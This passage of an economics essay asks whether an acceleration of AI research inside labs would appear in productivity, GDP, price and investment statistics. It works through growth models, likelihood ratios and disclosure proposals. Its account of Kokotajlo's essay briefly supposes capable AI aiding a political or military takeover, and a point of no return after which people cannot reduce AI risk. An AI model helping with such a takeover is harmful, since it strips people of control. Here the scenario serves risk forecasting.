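Cunningham and colleagues focus on one kind of research, but AI can also speed up chip design, and better chips let labs run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in each sector raises productivity in the others. Current research in this network changes the productivity of future research, whereas Hulten's network carries goods between industries within a single period.

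The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector help researchers in another. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips, which raise output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

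The Davidson team explains the condition more plainly in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. To check this, an economist needs labour's share of income, the degree of diminishing returns in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

Estimates from past research imply that explosive growth would follow if AI automated just 13% of tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly.

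For comparison, Acemoglu expects AI to affect tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's assumptions imply 30%. Both figures include tasks in which AI only helps a worker, while the 13% is the share that AI does instead of people.

In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. Economists call this a singularity. The model's equations stop making sense at that point, so the result is not a forecast of infinite output. It does suggest that fully automating one small research sector can have enormous effects if a few tasks elsewhere are automated too.

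The 13% threshold depends on the assumption that each task's share of spending stays constant, which rules out bottlenecks. The Davidson team considers bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still be explosive with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the 13% threshold then no longer applies. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take decades to change dramatically, and they describe their results as a statement about what is possible.

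The feedback loops could also differ in strength. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives about a 50% chance that software feedback alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements by researchers who take the possibility seriously, and they apply only once AI has automated AI research.

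### Whether capabilities can run ahead of GDP

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that growth must lag AI capabilities, because the capabilities have to exist before they can raise growth. This lag is the starting point of the case for a long gap between progress in the labs and its appearance in the statistics. The paper compares predicting AI from GDP with predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

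A lab may also use a model in its own research for months before selling it, and customers then need time to adopt it. These delays matter more during an acceleration. Suppose a lab takes a year to build one generation of models, and each later generation takes 70% as long as the one before. It would finish six generations within three years, compared with three at a steady pace. If each generation took three years after completion to affect output, GDP would not yet reflect any of the six when the lab finished the last.

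The counterargument is that labs have made progress over the past few years partly by using much more computing, which someone has to pay for. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth in computing for training at four to five times a year, and they describe its possible end as "running out of GDP", a phrase from forthcoming work by Halperin.

Spending on AI computing was 0.7% of US GDP in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey. If that share kept rising about 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about 9% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, and would exceed all of GDP by 2031. Unless GDP also grew much faster, spending growth would have to slow well before then.

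Labs can pay for computing with money from customers or investors. If customers pay, the gain should show up in GDP. Suppose a company pays a lab $100 for work that used to take $100 of labour, and the lab spends $14 on computing to do it. The lab has $86 left for research. The workers who used to do the work can produce $100 of something else, so after subtracting the $14 of computing, the country also gains $86.

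A lab that pays for research costing 4% of GDP in this way must therefore have raised GDP by about 4%. Over three years, that is more than a percentage point a year, well above the half point that would stand out. The two main exceptions are when the workers don't find other work, and when the lab takes its customers from another firm with high profits, so that much of the $86 only moves from one company to another.

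The link is weaker if investors pay, because they can fund research for years before it earns anything. GDP need not rise faster in the meantime, since the money would otherwise have paid for something else. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, not revenue, has paid for most of the labs' spending. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to increase spending about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each further increase, than to pay for a thousandfold increase at once.

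Growth in computing may already be slowing. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion of long-term trends, put the recent rate at about fivefold a year, expected it to fall within about two years, and thought it had probably dropped already. Besides money, local opposition also limits growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

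The cost argument is strongest against a long acceleration that depends on ever more computing. Investors could fund such an acceleration for perhaps two or three years, long enough for the labs to make much more progress than the statistics show. After that, revenue would have to rise enough to cover the costs, and revenue on that scale would be unlikely to leave GDP unchanged.

The argument does not apply to a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case Cunningham and colleagues' threshold covers. A lab above the threshold could keep speeding up without buying more computing power, so it would not need much more revenue. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that research needs computing power for experiments, and that limits on the growth of computing power may slow software progress.

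The evidence on how much computing power research needs is mixed. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs, which suggests that a lab without more chips would soon run short of computing power. Some studies find that recent algorithms help most when labs train very large models, so better algorithms might be of little use without more computing power. But labs may have found such algorithms only because they kept getting more chips, and they might have looked for different ones if their computing power had stayed the same. Two economists tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

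## What flat productivity figures say about the labs, and what would say more

Outsiders can't see how a lab uses its computing power or how much its models help its researchers, so many look for evidence in productivity statistics. The value of flat figures as evidence depends on how likely they would be if the labs had accelerated, compared with if they had not.

Suppose flat figures are 95% likely with a hidden acceleration and 98% likely without one. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 98, or about 0.97, so someone who sees flat figures should multiply their prior odds of an acceleration by 0.97. A person who thought an acceleration was as likely as not would go from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 0.97 to 1, or from 50% to 49.2%. Someone who started at 20% would end at 19.5%.

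A visible jump in productivity would be stronger evidence than flat figures. On the same assumptions, a jump is 5% likely if the labs are accelerating and 2% likely if they are not. That ratio of 2.5 would raise a 50% belief in an acceleration to 71%. An economist would still have to rule out other causes, such as the one that lifted TFP growth in 2021.

### How the ratio changes

The 95% and 98% figures are consistent with the ordinary noise in TFP growth, which is about 1 point a year. If "flat" means less than 2 points above average and the noise follows a bell curve, growth is flat about 98% of the time without an acceleration and 95% of the time with one that adds 0.35 points.

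The table applies the same reasoning to labs that double their pace, which adds one tripling of efficiency a year. A five-year average is less noisy, so a flat one is more informative.

| Labs' share of GDP | Extra growth a year | Ratio after one flat year | Ratio after five flat years | A 50% belief after five flat years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.22 points | 0.98 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 0.55 points | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44% |
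| 1% | 1.1 points | 0.83 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 2% | 2.2 points | 0.43 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

At Anthropic's current share of about 0.2%, an observer would learn almost nothing from even five flat years. At a share of 2%, one flat year would be more informative than five at 0.5%. People who dismiss flat figures today should therefore be ready to take them seriously in a few years if the labs keep growing.

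These ratios assume that customers get the full benefit of faster progress, that statisticians measure it correctly and that spending shares stay constant. If the progress never leaves the lab, the ratio is 1 in every cell of the table, so flat figures are not evidence for or against an acceleration.

Flat figures are much stronger evidence against claims about the whole economy than against claims about the labs. If AI had added 4 points to growth in 2025, the upper bound that Korinek and McKelvey calculated, a flat year would have been only about 2% likely. The likelihood ratio would be 0.02, which would reduce a 50% belief to about 2%. Belief in a claim that AI had added 1.5 points a year for two years would fall from 50% to about 32%.

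Flat productivity figures are not evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace. The latest annual TFP figure is for 2025, and METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace in a period that ran until October 2025. The 2025 figure would have been about the same whether or not Anthropic sped up after that.

### Christiano and Kokotajlo on growth as a signal

People who forecast AI disagree about whether large economic effects will come before or after the most important advances. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts that they will come before. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and to double over eight years before it doubles in two. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so weaker systems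 will already have transformed the economy by the time the most powerful ones arrive.

An economy that doubles in eight years grows about 9% a year, and one that doubles in four grows about 19%. World growth is around 3%, so someone who accepts Christiano's view has reason to think the most dramatic stage is still some years away. But Christiano gives about a one in three chance that the change will be fast, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

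Christiano also bases his expectations on economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long world output took to double. One doubling ended in 1765 after 200 years, and another ended in 1975 after 15. The next took 20 years, and output has taken longer still to double since 1995. This record can support either the view that growth tends to speed up or the view that it stopped speeding up half a century ago.

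Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters should not use economic growth to measure either one. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come years before world growth accelerates, though he accepts it could also come years after.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why economic growth could lag behind AI progress. The first very capable AI might cost $1 million a day to run, too expensive to replace ordinary workers but affordable for a political faction that wants an adviser. Raising growth across the economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while a political or military takeover could be quicker. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves. The reason closest to what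 the labs report is that AI could improve research tools so fast that much more powerful systems exist by the time an earlier generation has raised world growth above 3%.

Kokotajlo also objects to a common argument that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so people who accept the argument should now think transformative AI by 2032 is much less likely, while he can keep his forecast almost unchanged. His position is therefore harder to test with growth data, which is a weakness even if it is correct.

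Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A reader commented on the essay that population growth had doubled to 0.18% a year by 1700 and reached 0.41% over the following 120 years, so the world was already changing faster. The reader also thought data for single countries were more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better signal than world growth, but did not think this changed most of his argument. A single example is weak evidence either way, and he warned readers not to rely on it heavily.

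Kokotajlo later reviewed his essay, stood by it, and reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano replied that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so the products will have time to raise growth before much better AI arrives. Another reader supported Kokotajlo by citing research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that a major new technology can reduce output at first because firms have to pay for costly reorganisation.

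Much of this disagreement is about how long models take to affect productivity growth, which also determines which models flat figures are evidence about. With a one-year delay, growth in 2026 reflects the models of 2025, while with a five-year delay it reflects those of 2021, before ChatGPT.

### How much warning growth would give

Even without any delay, the warning could be short. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it was almost powerful enough to transform the economy. In a simple example from a reply to the post, AI output can fully replace human output and triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output.

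Five years before that year, AI would add 0.8 points to growth, which would be hard to tell from noise. In the next four years it would add 2.4, 7, 20 and 50 points respectively, so the figures would give about four years' warning. Christiano's prediction would also hold, though only just, because AI alone would slightly less than double output over those four years and ordinary growth would make up the difference.

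An acceleration is most likely to show up in the statistics in this case, because it assumes that AI can replace people in every task. If AI can do only some tasks, the remaining ones limit growth. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it, instead of relying on GDP. Delays in adoption do not affect this measure, but someone has to judge what AI could readily do.

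In work published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether advances in computing were about to cause a "singularity", in which growth keeps accelerating. He worked out what economic data should look like in that case, including faster productivity growth and changes in capital's share of income, and concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests are a sensible way to check for broad economic change. But his data came from before generative AI, and his tests would not have detected an acceleration confined to the labs even if one had already started.

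### Revenue, prices and capital income

Companies report revenue every quarter, while statisticians publish TFP for the whole economy once a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with a few exceptions such as Anthropic. Rising revenue is good evidence that customers find the products useful, but weaker evidence of faster research, because a lab can also gain sales by taking customers from rivals or finding new uses for existing models. Revenue also understates the benefit to customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots, and the results implied benefits well above the companies' revenues.

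Research spending can rise before revenue does, since investors pay for much of it, but it measures effort rather than discoveries. Faster progress without faster growth in spending would be a much better sign of an acceleration than either figure alone.

Prices at a fixed level of ability come closer to measuring progress. If the price of a given AI service falls 40% a year while other prices and profit margins stay the same, the same inputs must be producing about 1.7 times as much of the service each year as the year before. Bontadini and colleagues therefore treat falling AI prices as a sign that productivity is growing faster in the industries that make AI than in those that use it.

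An acceleration should therefore make prices fall faster. Korinek and McKelvey found that each year a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI as the year before. If the pace of improvement doubled, it would buy 256 times as much, and prices would fall 99.6% a year instead of 94%. But a price war or better chips would also make prices fall faster, even if the labs had discovered nothing, and a lab with little competition could keep its prices high after a breakthrough. A model that a lab uses only in its own research has no price at all.

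The share of income that goes to AI software and equipment could show whether AI is replacing workers. Suppose this capital earns $2 for every $100 that workers earn, and the cost of using it then halves. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is 2, companies buy so much more AI that it earns $4 for every $100 of wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, it earns $1.41.

A rise in this share at the labs is evidence that AI is taking over research, while a rise at law firms and factories shows that AI is spreading through the economy. The national figure combines the two, and separating them would require firm-level data. Even with that data, the share could rise because a few labs have the market power to charge high prices.

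### A separate account for AI

Official statistics don't treat AI as a separate industry, so Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates could form the basis of a satellite account, which brings together data on one kind of activity in one place without changing GDP. Economists already group activity across industries in a similar way to study energy or tradable goods.

Korinek and McKelvey would also like statistics that treat AI as a separate economy trading with the human one. Electricity and computing would count as AI's imports, the services it sells to people as its exports, and model training as investment. They want to start while AI is still a small part of the economy, because statistical systems take years to build.

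A separate account would mainly help people studying the labs by providing a regular estimate of the labs' weight in GDP. Every calculation of what flat productivity figures mean depends on that weight. The account would be less useful for detecting a research acceleration. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for training output assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate from a 2024 study. If the true gain rose to ninefold, their account would still record a threefold gain until someone updated the assumption.

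### Investment as a sign of expectations

Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars only when they expect a return, so their spending is evidence of what they believe about AI. Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning to estimate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending of five large technology companies.

They start with the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, before the boom. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the companies were spending just enough to make up for that loss. The companies' capital was therefore worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital.

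Over four years, the companies have to pay for the extra capital and replace what wears out. Wachter and Wachter assume that all the expansion happens in the first year. Total investment is then:

$620 billion × (1.75 × gain − 0.75)

Actual and forecast spending for 2024–27 is $2,452 billion. Solving for the gain gives about 2.7.

Almost half of the spending total is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the companies had given formal guidance. If spending that year stayed at the 2026 level, the gain would be about 2.4. But some of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If half of it had nothing to do with AI and that half continued at the same level, the gain would be about 4.4. The calculation also assumes that investors require the same return as before and that the companies expect only to break even.

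A larger problem is that the companies may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, and that companies competing for the same customers may expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market. They recalculated the gain separately for each company, as though it expected to be the only survivor, and got figures from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This suggests that rivalry doesn't explain everything, but the recalculation doesn't correct for all five companies being too optimistic about AI itself. The companies could also be investing too little, for example because their managers are cautious.

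The step from the AI sector's productivity to GDP is less well supported than the 2.7 estimate. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector is 3.1% of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold gain adds 5 points to GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that all AI value added was only 0.8% of GDP in 2025. With that share, the same gain would add about 1.4 points.

Wachter and Wachter's higher scenarios, with GDP gains of 20 and 58 points by 2030, assume one or two further 2.7-fold gains. They set the chance of each at 50% a year for two years because that represents the greatest uncertainty, not because they had evidence for it.

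Their calculation also does not show whether research in the labs has sped up, because companies would build the same data centres if they expected demand for today's models to grow quickly. Spending would be better evidence about research if companies kept increasing it after seeing the labs' unpublished results, but outsiders would still have to guess which results the companies had seen.

### What the labs could publish

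Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without giving away much about their methods. They mainly ask for data on how fast algorithms are improving, how labs divide their research budgets, and how much AI contributes to research.

| What a lab would publish | What it would help outsiders to work out |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is improving |
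| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers | How fast total research effort is growing |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Whether growth in headcount reflects growth in research staff |
| Results of AI agents on real training problems | How much research AI can do without people |
| Trials in which some researchers get a better model | How much a better model speeds up research |
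| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both | Whether a shortage of computing power limits research |

How a lab splits its spending affects how much its total research effort grows. Suppose that in a year a lab's staff grows 1.5-fold, its computing power for experiments threefold, and its computing power for running AI researchers tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues combine such growth rates by weighting each one by its share of spending. If 30% of the budget goes to staff, 60% to experiments and 10% to AI researchers, total research effort grows about 2.7-fold. If staff still get 30% but experiments get 40% and AI researchers 30%, it grows 3.5-fold.

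Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples under both budgets. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 14% under the first budget and about 18% under the second. An outsider who knows only how fast each input grew can't tell which threshold applies.

The total research budget would also help, but outsiders would need a price index to work out how much research it bought. Researchers' pay and the price of computing change at very different rates, and no existing index fits that mix. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each lab build its own. They would also like labs to give teams random amounts of computing power and staff to see which matters more, though they admit this would be expensive. Asking managers what they could achieve with more of each would be the cheapest substitute but probably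 the least reliable, since they would be guessing about conditions they had never worked under.

A lab that publishes its own data can choose figures that make it look fast to investors or safe to regulators. Audited accounts can confirm the lab's total spending, but an auditor would normally have no reason to check how the lab divided its computing power between experiments and AI researchers. Confirming that split would take an outside reviewer with access to the lab's internal records and the right to publish the findings.
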